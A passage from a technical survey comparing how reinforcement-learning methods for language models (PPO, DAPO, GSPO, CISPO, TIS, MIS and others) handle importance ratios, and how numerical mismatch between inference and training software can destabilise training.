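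Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks. They trained for a million steps on each task, with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty in place of clipping scored 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task ended far below random. These results made 0.2 the usual default. However, they are weak evidence about the best range for a language model, because the rewards came from a simulator and the policies had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

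### The ratio as a weight and as a trust region

PPO uses the importance ratio in two ways. It scales a token's gradient by the ratio to correct for sampling from $\mu$. It also uses the ratio as a measure of distance to define a trust region, a limit on how far one round of updates may move the learner. This second use determines whether the token contributes at all.

A single token's ratio is a poor measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the two-token example, the ratio is 1.125 if the rollout contains A and 0.5 if it contains B. With a negative advantage, PPO would keep A and drop B, even though the distance between the distributions is the same. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* also argues that dependence on the sampled token adds noise to the trust region.

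Most later methods can be understood as changing one of these uses of the ratio. DAPO adjusts the limits of the trust region, GSPO measures distance over the whole answer, and CISPO keeps the importance weight but has no trust region. Decoupled PPO uses a separate ratio for each purpose.

### DAPO's wider upper limit

DAPO, an algorithm ByteDance published in 2025, keeps PPO's rule but sets the two limits separately, at 0.8 and 1.28. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a widely adopted default for avoiding entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on a few continuations and its answers become less varied.

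The upper limit matters most for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. But a good token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once its probability passes 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets this token reach 0.0128 in one round, and these gains compound over many rounds. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, so bad tokens still lose their gradient after a 20% fall. Like PPO, DAPO discards the gradients of clipped tokens, but it clips fewer of the tokens whose probability is rising.

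The right upper limit is hard to guess. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with verifiable mathematics rewards, raising the limit up to a point increased the accuracy that training eventually approached, but raising it further reduced that accuracy. Most settings they examined mainly affected how fast the model learned.

### GSPO's ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which in most RLHF is the whole answer. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

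$$s=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T},$$

and applies PPO's clipping rule to $s$. An answer that passes has the gradient

$$s\,A\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so every token has the same weight. If a good answer's $s$ exceeds the upper limit, or a bad answer's $s$ falls below the lower one, the whole answer drops out. Taking the root keeps a few unusual tokens from dominating the ratio and lets one clip range serve answers of different lengths.

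Length normalization also means that $s$ is no longer the exact importance weight for the answer. The GSPO paper clips $s$ at 0.9997 and 1.0004, which corresponds to an ordinary sequence ratio between about 0.74 and 1.49 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and between about 0.05 and 55 for 10,000 tokens. Within these limits $s$ is always within 0.04% of 1, so multiplying by it barely changes the update. GSPO therefore acts mostly as a trust region, even though it was motivated by importance sampling.

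For answers sampled from $\mu$, the logarithm of each token ratio averages $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, so a typical $s$ is below 1 whenever the policies differ. The 100-token rollout with 80 As and 20 Bs has $s = 0.957$, far below GSPO's lower limit. If its reward is below average, GSPO discards all 100 tokens, whereas PPO would discard only the 20 Bs. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO cannot distinguish between segments of a long chain of reasoning.

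Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using verifiable rewards and four updates per batch. They tuned GRPO's clipping limits to 0.8 and 1.27. GRPO also needed routing replay to train normally, because each update changed about 10% of the experts the model selected for the same text, which made the token ratios vary widely. GSPO trained stably without routing replay and reached higher training accuracy for the same compute. It also did better on competition mathematics and programming, though the paper shows the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

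GSPO achieved this while clipping about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO clipped. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, but GSPO also had a much tighter trust region and treated the routers differently, so the comparison does not isolate that cause. They also argue on theoretical grounds that one sampled token per prefix cannot correct a distribution. This claim is too strong, because averaging over many prefixes in a batch reduces the noise in the individual weights. The same team later defended token ratios as a first-order approximation.

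### CISPO's capped weights

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced CISPO, or Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, to keep tokens that PPO would drop. Despite the name, CISPO truncates. It treats the ratio as a constant weight, caps it, and applies the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\min(\rho_t,c)\,A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

With a cap of 5, all four cases in the PPO table keep their gradients, with weights of 1.3 or 0.7. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the cap as preventing excessively large updates. Its version sets the lower limit to zero, so a token's weight can fall toward zero as the token becomes improbable under the learner.

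The cap also limits noise. Because $\min(\rho_t,c)^2\le c\,\rho_t$ and $\rho_t$ averages 1, the second moment of the weight cannot exceed $c$. However, ratios of 5 and 500 get the same weight once both exceed the cap, and Lambert describes the choice as a trade of bias for variance. Capping also means that a baseline term no longer averages to zero, so it shifts the expected update. CISPO also has no trust region. If a token with positive advantage has already become much more probable, the update keeps raising its probability, with a weight that grows until it reaches the cap.

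Li and Liu recommend truncating the weight of the whole answer, which gives its second moment the same bound at any length but can cause severe bias. In the example with 100 independent tokens, a cap of 5 reduces the average weight from 1 to about 0.32. The reduction is this large because the capped rollouts, though rare in the data, are common under the learner. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Lambert describes, also weights whole answers, but it gives those with positive reward a weight of 1 and those with negative reward their ratio, capped at 1.

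### Decoupled PPO

If PPO measures distance from the policy that generated a stale rollout, earlier updates may have used up much of its range before the current round begins. Decoupled PPO avoids this with a third policy, the proximal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, which anchors the trust region:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\Big)A_t\right).$$

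*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces this separation to a 2022 paper by Hilton and colleagues and names the asynchronous system AReaL among those that use it. The two ratios, $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}/\mu$, multiply to $\pi/\mu$, so a token that is not clipped keeps its full weight. Clipping depends only on $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, which measures how far the policy has moved from the anchor.

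Suppose the upper clipping threshold is 1.2 and a token with positive advantage became 1.25 times as probable between the rollout policy $\mu$ and the proximal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$. The latest updates have raised its probability by another 4%, so the full ratio $\pi/\mu$ is 1.3. Ordinary PPO clips this ratio and drops the token. Decoupled PPO clips only $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, which is 1.04, so it keeps the token with a weight of 1.3. If $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}/\mu$ is instead 0.8 and $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ is 1.25, the full ratio is 1, so ordinary PPO keeps the token and decoupled PPO drops it.

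As Li notes, this allows rollouts from replay buffers, stale checkpoints or different workers. The system must also obtain the anchor's probability for every token, which may take another pass through the network. The clip does not limit the outer weight $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}/\mu$, which can still be extreme. Truncated and masked importance sampling limit its effect.

### Truncating or masking the mismatch

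Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed truncated importance sampling (TIS) for differences between training and inference software. With $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ as the anchor, the outer weight becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$, which compares two computations with the same model weights. TIS replaces it with

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu},\,C\right)$$

and leaves PPO's clip to handle policy lag. CISPO, by contrast, usually caps the full ratio $\pi/\mu$. Yao and colleagues found tokens to which the inference program vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training software a probability of 0, so the mismatch was not always a small rounding difference.

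The workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* compares training a 32-billion-parameter model on 32 graphics processors with and without truncated importance sampling (TIS), which corrects for the mismatch. It reports that TIS improved ordinary 16-bit training. When the inference software used faster 8-bit arithmetic, TIS kept final performance at the level obtained with 16-bit rollouts. The paper studies reasoning models, which developers normally train with verifiable rewards, so it does not show how TIS behaves with a learned reward model.

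Masked importance sampling (MIS) uses the ratio as the weight up to the threshold and sets the weight to zero above it. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.05, a ratio of 50. With a threshold of 2, TIS trains on the token with a weight of 2, while MIS ignores it. Since both programs use the same model parameters, a ratio this large is more likely to reflect a numerical fault than anything worth learning. But MIS also discards any valid reward signal from that token.

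MIS can also use the product of the ratios over the whole answer, but one faulty token can then remove thousands of sound ones. Bai and colleagues describe IcePop, a method from Ant Group's Ling team that masks individual tokens whose ratios fall below a lower limit or above an upper one. The lower limit has a limited effect if the ratio serves as the weight, because a token with a ratio of 0.1 already has only a tenth of its normal effect.

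DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a mask for whole answers that depends on the sign of the advantage. Liu and colleagues report that it adopted their method of masking by the geometric mean. In the form that Swift implements, the mask removes an answer only if

$$A<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\tau .$$

On average over rollouts, the sum measures $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ per token. It includes lag and mismatch because $\mu$ is the distribution the inference software used. For the rollout with 80 As and 20 Bs, the sum is 0.044. A threshold of 0.03 would remove that rollout if its reward were below average and keep it if its reward were above average. The mask therefore discards evidence about mistakes that the current learner is unlikely to make, while keeping successes that the learner would rarely produce.

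An average can also hide a large mismatch at a single token. One token with a log ratio of 10, meaning that $\mu$ gave it 22,000 times the learner's probability, adds only 0.001 to the average of a 10,000-token answer. GSPO's $s$ can hide such a token in the same way, but a token mask would catch it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues more broadly that masking and clipping suppress extreme samples without removing the growing mismatch that produces them, and that long runs can still collapse.

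### Accept-reject sampling

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* proposes Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), which randomly sets some importance weights to 1. At each position, let $M_t$ be the largest ratio $\pi/\mu$ of any token in the vocabulary, and let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of the sampled token. SIS accepts the sampled token with probability $\rho_t/M_t$ and gives accepted tokens a weight of 1. Rejected tokens keep their ratio, subject to the base algorithm's clipping rule.

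SIS builds on rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. In the two-token example, $M_t$ is 1.125, so SIS always accepts A and accepts B 44% of the time. The accepted tokens are therefore 90% A and 10% B, which exactly matches the learner's distribution.

The resulting gradient is biased because the rejected tokens stay in the batch, although the paper treats it as equivalent to the token-weighted gradient. A's share of the total weight should be 0.9, its probability under the learner, but SIS gives it 0.8. B should get 0.1 but gets 0.144, with 0.089 from accepted tokens and 0.056 from rejected tokens at half weight. Dropping the rejected tokens and multiplying the rest by $M_t$ would remove the bias. In general, the expected weight under SIS is $\rho_t\,[1+(1-\rho_t)/M_t]$, which is closer to 1 than $\rho_t$ is. SIS is therefore better described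 as shrinking the weights towards 1, with the strongest effect on high ratios.

Finding $M_t$ over a full vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so the implementation searches only the ten tokens most likely under $\mu$. This search adds about 1% to the training step time. SIS drops only the tokens that the underlying clipping rule drops, but it discards most of the information in the accepted tokens' ratios.

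### Layerwise perturbation

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, try to prevent extreme ratios from arising. Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation (ALP) adds random noise to the hidden states entering each layer when the training software computes the learner's probabilities. The noise is Gaussian, and training adjusts its size. The ratio is then

$$\rho_t^{\mathrm{ALP}}=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\ \text{noise})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

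with the usual clipping applied to it. The behaviour policy has no added noise.

The method adds noise during training because numerical mismatch also acts like small noise inside the network. If a slight disturbance can change a token's probability greatly, mismatch produces extreme ratios. Training under noise moves the weights toward values where such disturbances change the probabilities less. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the perturbed model and the inference model. Its main term is proportional to the squared size of the mismatch divided by the noise variance. More noise therefore keeps this term small for a larger mismatch, but the proof also requires that the noise not distort the policy too much.

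ALP also avoids separate thresholds for lag and mismatch. Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$ is 2.5 and $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is 0.44. MIS with a threshold of 2 drops the token, although the learner's full ratio $\pi/\mu$ is only 1.1. ALP uses the full ratio, so it would keep the token unless the noise changed the ratio a great deal. However, ALP's ratio is less precise, because its numerator is no longer the probability the learner would use when generating text.

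### What each rule does to an extreme ratio

In this table, "good" and "bad" mean a positive and a negative advantage. A ratio is too high or too low when it is beyond the method's limit.

| Rule | Ratio it examines | Ratio too high | Ratio too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, token | Drops good tokens, keeps bad ones at full weight | Drops bad tokens, keeps good ones at low weight |
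| DAPO | $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, token | As PPO, but from 1.28 | As PPO |
| GSPO | Geometric mean of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, answer | Drops good answers | Drops bad answers |
| CISPO | $\pi/\mu$, token | Caps the weight | Keeps the low weight |
| Decoupled PPO | $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, token | As PPO | As PPO |
| TIS | $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$, token | Caps the weight | Keeps the low weight |
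| MIS | $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$, token or answer | Drops the token or answer | Keeps the low weight |
| IcePop | $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$, token | Drops the token | Drops the token |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 mask | Geometric mean of $\pi/\mu$, answer | Keeps the answer | Drops bad answers |
| SIS | $\pi/\mu$, token | Usually sets the weight to 1 | Usually leaves the ratio to the underlying rule |
| ALP | $\pi/\mu$ with noise, token or answer | As PPO, with fewer extreme ratios | As PPO, with fewer extreme ratios |

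### Head-to-head comparisons

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* compares several of these rules on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO scored 49.1%, DAPO 51.2%, GSPO 52.4% and CISPO 54.4%. GRPO without importance weights scored 47.3%. Adding SIS raised GRPO to 52.6% and DAPO to 55.1%, the highest score. However, in the paper's test of how many candidate tokens to search, DAPO with SIS scored only 54.2% at the standard setting of ten. This is slightly below CISPO's score, so the evidence doesn't show that SIS is better than CISPO's simple cap.

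SIS helped more clearly on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, raising DAPO's average from 53.3% to 58.1%. DAPO alone collapsed in a test of routing mismatch on that model. SIS and routing replay each reduced the instability, and using both gave the highest accuracy.

Ye and colleagues tested masking and ALP on mathematics, also with verifiable rewards. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 32 sampled answers per problem. "Single ratio" clips $\pi/\mu$ directly, without a separate factor for mismatch.

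| Method | 1.5B model | 4B model | 7B model using Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.8 | 66.2 | 46.6 |
| Single ratio, answer | 34.8 | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| MIS, token | 36.4 | 65.3 | 48.7 |
| MIS, answer | 35.5 | not tested | 46.9 |
| ALP, token | 37.9 | not tested | 49.6 |
| ALP, answer | 36.8 | 67.5 | 50.5 |

With ratios computed over whole answers, separating out the mismatch and masking it scored 0.7 points higher than using the single ratio on the smallest model and 0.3 points higher on the largest. Token masking scored higher than GRPO on two of the three models but lower on the 4-billion-parameter one. ALP had the highest average on all three models, but its advantage depended on adding noise throughout the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model, restricting the noise to the early, middle or late layers lowered the score to between 48.3% and 48.7%, no better than token masking.

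Token-level ALP did better than answer-level ALP without tools, but worse with them. Ye and colleagues suggest that token ratios preserve more signal when the policies stay close, but that the ratios' bias matters more over several rounds of tool use.

Khatri and colleagues ran much longer comparisons, as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, sampling 16 answers to each. To separate fast learning from a high final level, they fitted the curve

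$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is compute, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_\infty$ is the ceiling that training approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and a larger $B$ means a steeper rise.

The first comparison used asynchronous training with a lag of up to eight updates. GSPO and CISPO both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO later in training. Khatri and colleagues then built a full recipe around CISPO and replaced one component at a time, running each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Switching back to DAPO kept the ceiling within the 0.02 margin they had estimated from three repeated runs. It mainly reduced efficiency, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77.

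The change in DAPO's relative performance probably has to do with numerical precision. The full recipe computes the model's output layer in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces training-inference mismatch, and Khatri and colleagues found that this helps GRPO and DAPO especially. If so, part of CISPO's advantage in the first comparison came from tolerating a mismatch that better software can remove. Lag seems to matter in a similar way, since Lei and colleagues found that CISPO's lead over GRPO was small at low lag and much larger at high lag.

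CISPO was also the easiest to tune. Its results did not differ significantly between caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas changing DAPO's upper limit changed its performance ceiling. GSPO did not work well with its published clip range in this set-up, but its results varied little once the upper limit was around 1.004 or 1.005.

Khatri and colleagues found GSPO less reliable than its developers had. Several of their runs diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not a larger mixture-of-experts model, and they found no bug that would explain the divergence. Their clip range was about ten times as wide as the one in the GSPO paper, and their rollouts could be staler. Either difference might account for the conflicting results.

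## Mismatch between the generating and training software

The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can give the same token different probabilities even when they use the same weights. The difference is usually tiny, but it exists from the first update, and PPO's clipping was not designed to handle it. Experiments with software that produces bitwise identical probabilities show that this mismatch alone can make training collapse. Developers can reduce the mismatch by changing the arithmetic. They can also remove it entirely, which slows the software, though the slowdown shrank sharply during 2026.

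### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Just above 2, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.015625 apart. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives a number exactly halfway between 2 and the next value, which the computer rounds to 2. Adding 0.0078125 again also gives 2. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.015625, and the total is 2.015625.

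A language model computes sums like this at every layer, and the two kinds of software add the terms in different orders. Each uses its own kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). Inference kernels are built to produce one token at a time for many rollouts, and training kernels are built to process whole answers. A large model must also be split across several chips, and the split determines which partial sums are added first. Training usually needs a different split from inference because it also has to store gradients.

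Even a single kernel can give different results for the same input, because many kernels divide their work according to how many sequences they are processing. Caching has a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) ran 80 episodes of a tool-using agent with and without prefix caching, which reuses stored results for text that several requests share. The experiment involved no training or reward. Turning the cache on changed what the agent did in 36.2% of episodes at 16-bit precision and 75.0% at 4-bit. With caching off, 800 repeated episodes showed no differences.

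In some newer models, the mismatch also arises because training and generation use different algorithms. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes this for Gated DeltaNet, a layer that replaces ordinary attention with a running summary of the text. Training software processes the text in chunks, while inference software updates the summary one token at a time. The two methods are mathematically identical, but in Jiang's comparison individual outputs of a layer differed by up to 0.25.

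The gap widens further when developers generate in 8-bit arithmetic to save time but train in 16-bit. According to LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), this mismatch grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Using 8-bit arithmetic for both removes the mismatch caused by the difference in precision, but not the mismatch caused by different kernels.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to this mismatch, because a change in the router's choice of experts alters the input to every later layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared a dense model, which has no router, with a mixture-of-experts model. In the dense model, the differences between the two programs were small and bounded, as expected from rounding error. In the mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but there was a long tail of large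 ones, which grew heavier as the programs chose different experts at more layers.

Yu and colleagues also explain why the same disturbance affects some importance ratios much more than others. Let $p$ be the training software's probability for a token and $q$ the inference software's, and let $e^{\varepsilon}$ be the odds $p/(1-p)$ divided by the odds $q/(1-q)$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

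Suppose the training software's odds for a token are twice the inference software's, so $e^{\varepsilon}=2$. If the training software gives the token probability $p=0.01$, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.99, but if $p=0.99$, it is only 1.01. The measured size of $\varepsilon$ barely depended on how confident the model was. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore acts mostly on low-probability tokens, even if $\varepsilon$ is no larger for them than for others. The proposed remedy is a cap that tightens as $p$ rises. With verifiable mathematics rewards, this cap gave the highest average score of the corrections tested on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

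### Recomputing the old probabilities or keeping the sampler's

PPO and GRPO need the probability that each token had before the current round of updates. The training software can recompute it by running the finished rollout through the old weights, which gives $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. With bypass, it skips this pass and uses the probability $\mu$ that the inference software recorded while sampling.

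The choice between recomputation and bypass can decide whether a token contributes to the update. Suppose the inference software sampled a token with probability 0.40, the training software gives it 0.50 with the same weights, and a few updates have since raised this to 0.52. The recomputed ratio is 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, while the bypass ratio is 0.52/0.40, or 1.30. If the token has a positive advantage and the upper limit is 1.2, it contributes under recomputation but not under bypass. Bypass would have excluded it even before the first update, because the mismatch alone makes the ratio 0.50/0.40, or 1.25.

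Recomputation removes the mismatch from the ratios used for clipping. On the first update every ratio is exactly 1, as if the training software had generated the rollouts itself, so the update doesn't correct for the true sampling probabilities. Bypass includes this correction, but numerical differences use up part of the clipping range. Jiang cites what seems to be an extreme case, a run by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward, whose type Jiang doesn't specify, collapsed at around step 20. A run with matching software clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

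### Training with and without mismatch

It is hard to tell whether mismatch caused an ordinary run to fail. In work by Liu and colleagues, four GRPO runs collapsed with a 14-billion-parameter model that used tools to solve reasoning tasks, a setting that normally uses verifiable rewards. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so policy lag could not explain all four failures, and the usual remedies did not help. This suggested that the software mismatch was the cause, but there were no matching runs without it for comparison.

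*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, published in May 2026, introduced VeXact, an inference engine that gives exactly the same token probabilities as the training program FSDP. VeXact shares its model code with the training software and uses kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The comparison runs used the ordinary inference program vLLM. All the training was on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards.

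The mismatch in the ordinary set-up looked harmless on average, but it could be large for individual tokens. In one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model's answer to a competition problem, the inference and training software gave most tokens nearly the same probability. After "The problem states", however, the inference software produced "that", while the most likely continuation under the training software was a colon and a new line. In the GRPO runs, the largest difference in log-probability within a batch could reach about 1, a probability ratio of about 2.7 or its inverse.

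The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no lag and no clipping. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280.

| Engine | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

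AIME is a mathematics competition whose problems were held out from training. The VeXact run was still improving when it reached these scores. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same contrast in stability. Since only the engine differed, these runs are strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse. However, the evidence for the large model comes from a single pair of runs, because the study repeated only its GRPO comparison with other random seeds.

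The GRPO runs used the 1.7-billion-parameter model and made four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero soon after step 1,610. With vLLM and bypass, it declined to about 0.4 and stayed there. Training was also more stable with VeXact than with vLLM for two other random seeds, another set of mathematics problems and a small Llama model.

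The two methods failed for different reasons. Recomputation skewed the update. The study measured this by calculating each unclipped token's contribution to the loss, $-(r-1)A$, where $r$ is the ratio and $A$ the advantage, so the contribution is zero when the ratio is 1. The contributions stayed near zero when calculated with the sampler's probabilities, but with recomputed probabilities they separated according to the sign of the advantage, and shifted more for tokens in below-average answers. The error was therefore systematic and could build up over many updates. Standard monitoring did not reveal it, because the estimated KL divergence between the learner and the recomputed old policy stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

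Bypass uses the right denominator, but the gradient still passes through the training software. At best, it improves the policy as that software computes it, but the rollouts come from a slightly different policy. To test whether the improvements carried over, the study trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for ten steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and checked how the probabilities of past tokens changed after the updates. For 17.3% of tokens, the change went against the sign of the advantage, so good tokens became less likely or bad ones more likely, compared with 0% of tokens with VeXact.

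The study interprets this as the optimiser exploiting numerical quirks of the training software. Rounding differences may be a simpler explanation, since one update changes many probabilities only slightly, and reversing the sign of such small changes might not do much harm. The 17.3% figure shows that updates do not carry over exactly to the inference software, but not how much of the later fall in reward this caused.

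### Which corrections came close

The study also used VeXact as a reference to check how well the usual corrections recover mismatch-free training. It tested four combinations of these corrections on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. All four rejected whole answers with too much mismatch, and two also used truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's loss by its capped mismatch ratio.

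Rejection worked better when it was based on $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$, which contains only mismatch, than on $\pi/\mu$, which also includes the learner's latest updates. Adding TIS with a cap of 2 brought the reward curve closest to VeXact's. The choice between $-\log r$ and $r-1-\log r$ as the rejection score made little difference, although only the first can be negative for some tokens and so let errors cancel.

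The versions without TIS clipped the bypass ratio, while those with TIS clipped the recomputed ratio and corrected for the mismatch separately. Part of TIS's advantage in this test could therefore come from keeping numerical differences out of the clipped ratio, rather than from the cap.

These results are encouraging for anyone who cannot change the inference software, but they come from one small dense model, which lacks the routing disagreements that produce the largest ratios. The corrections also discard some useful rollouts. The best thresholds may vary between set-ups, so a developer without a mismatch-free run for comparison cannot directly tell whether a correction has recovered everything that was lost.

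Rounding does not depend on where the reward comes from, so training on human preferences has the same numerical problem. It may do less damage there, because ordinary chat answers are often much shorter than the 20,480 tokens allowed in the large VeXact experiment, which leaves fewer positions where the two programs can give different results.

### Reducing the mismatch

Some fixes address one cause at a time with little loss of speed. One is to use FP16, another 16-bit format, in both programs. FP16 stores ten bits of a number's fraction where bfloat16 stores seven, so its values are eight times closer together and rounding errors are smaller. But it cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 reaches about $3\times10^{38}$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, accept that FP16 can ease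 collapses but warn that numbers too large for the format may make gradients explode. FP16 also doesn't change the order in which each program adds numbers, so some mismatch remains. *Beyond Precision* found that an FP16 run collapsed much as the bfloat16 run had in a test with verifiable mathematics rewards.

In routing replay, the inference software records which experts it used for each token, and the training software then uses the same ones (Wang, 2026). This removes the sudden jumps caused by different routing but not the smaller rounding differences. The system has to store and transfer these expert choices. For a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token in each, that is 384 choices per token, or about 8 megabytes for an answer of 20,480 tokens at one byte per choice.

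Developers often combine such measures. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which training and inference share one engine and one copy of the weights. The system computes the model's final scores for each token in 32-bit arithmetic, and training reuses the experts chosen during generation. A small numerical gap remains because training and inference use different kernels, and rollouts can still be stale.

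### Removing it, and the cost in speed

Exact agreement requires every operation that affects rounding to happen in the same order in both programs. The main tool is the batch-invariant kernel, which processes a sequence the same way regardless of how many others are in the batch. VeXact builds on kernels from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot switch to the fastest way of dividing the work for each batch.

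vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, an early open-source demonstration, matched every forward operation between vLLM and the training program TorchTitan. When trained on GSM8K with a reward for correct answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a higher reward over 100 steps than it did with mismatched kernels. But the run was 2.4 times slower, and the developers had to maintain two copies of the model code, which any small edit could cause to stop matching.

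IsoExec, from August 2026, makes the training and inference programs follow a shared specification of every choice that affects rounding. It also fixes the order in which results from different chips are added, so the two programs can still split the model across chips differently. Gated DeltaNet was harder to align. Using the token-by-token algorithm everywhere made training a layer 4.4 times slower, and using the chunk algorithm everywhere made generation 37 times slower. Jiang's compromise keeps the token-by-token arithmetic but runs chunks in parallel, which made each stage 1.4 to 1.7 times slower.

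Exact agreement became more practical in the autumn. In *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an October version of vLLM that matches the training software on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a November extension to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1. They now use an AI agent to match the generating software to the training software for each new model.

| Software | Model | Reported cost |
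|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan | 1.7 billion parameters | Whole run 2.4 times slower |
| IsoExec | 35 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Full training step 25.3% longer |
| vLLM, October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.7% fewer tokens generated per second |
| vLLM, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Generation step within 10% of the fast version |

The last two figures cover only generation, so they are not directly comparable with the others. If generation takes 48% of each step, as in Jiang's baseline, an 8.7% drop in generation speed would lengthen the step by about 5%, plus any slowdown in training. Marek and Ryabinin wrote in September 2026 that removing mismatch completely was impractical because it reduces rollout efficiency. The October figure makes that claim hard to defend for models with matching software.

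Google followed on November 16 with an exact match between training and inference on its TPU chips, which Zhang and colleagues verified on 64 chips. Their method keeps separate programs for training and inference, but the training software reuses the inference kernels for its forward pass and adds rules for computing gradients. To locate a mismatch, they compare each token's probability as calculated during generation, when the inference software rereads the whole answer, and by the training software. If the first two differ, the fault is inside the inference software, and if the last two differ, it is between the two programs.

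Exact agreement does not always improve reward quickly. Jiang found no meaningful gain over 50 steps on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. This is unsurprising, since the large vLLM run in the VeXact study kept improving for 280 steps before it declined. A short comparison measures the overhead of exact software but can easily miss the collapse that the software is meant to prevent.

### The learning-rate account

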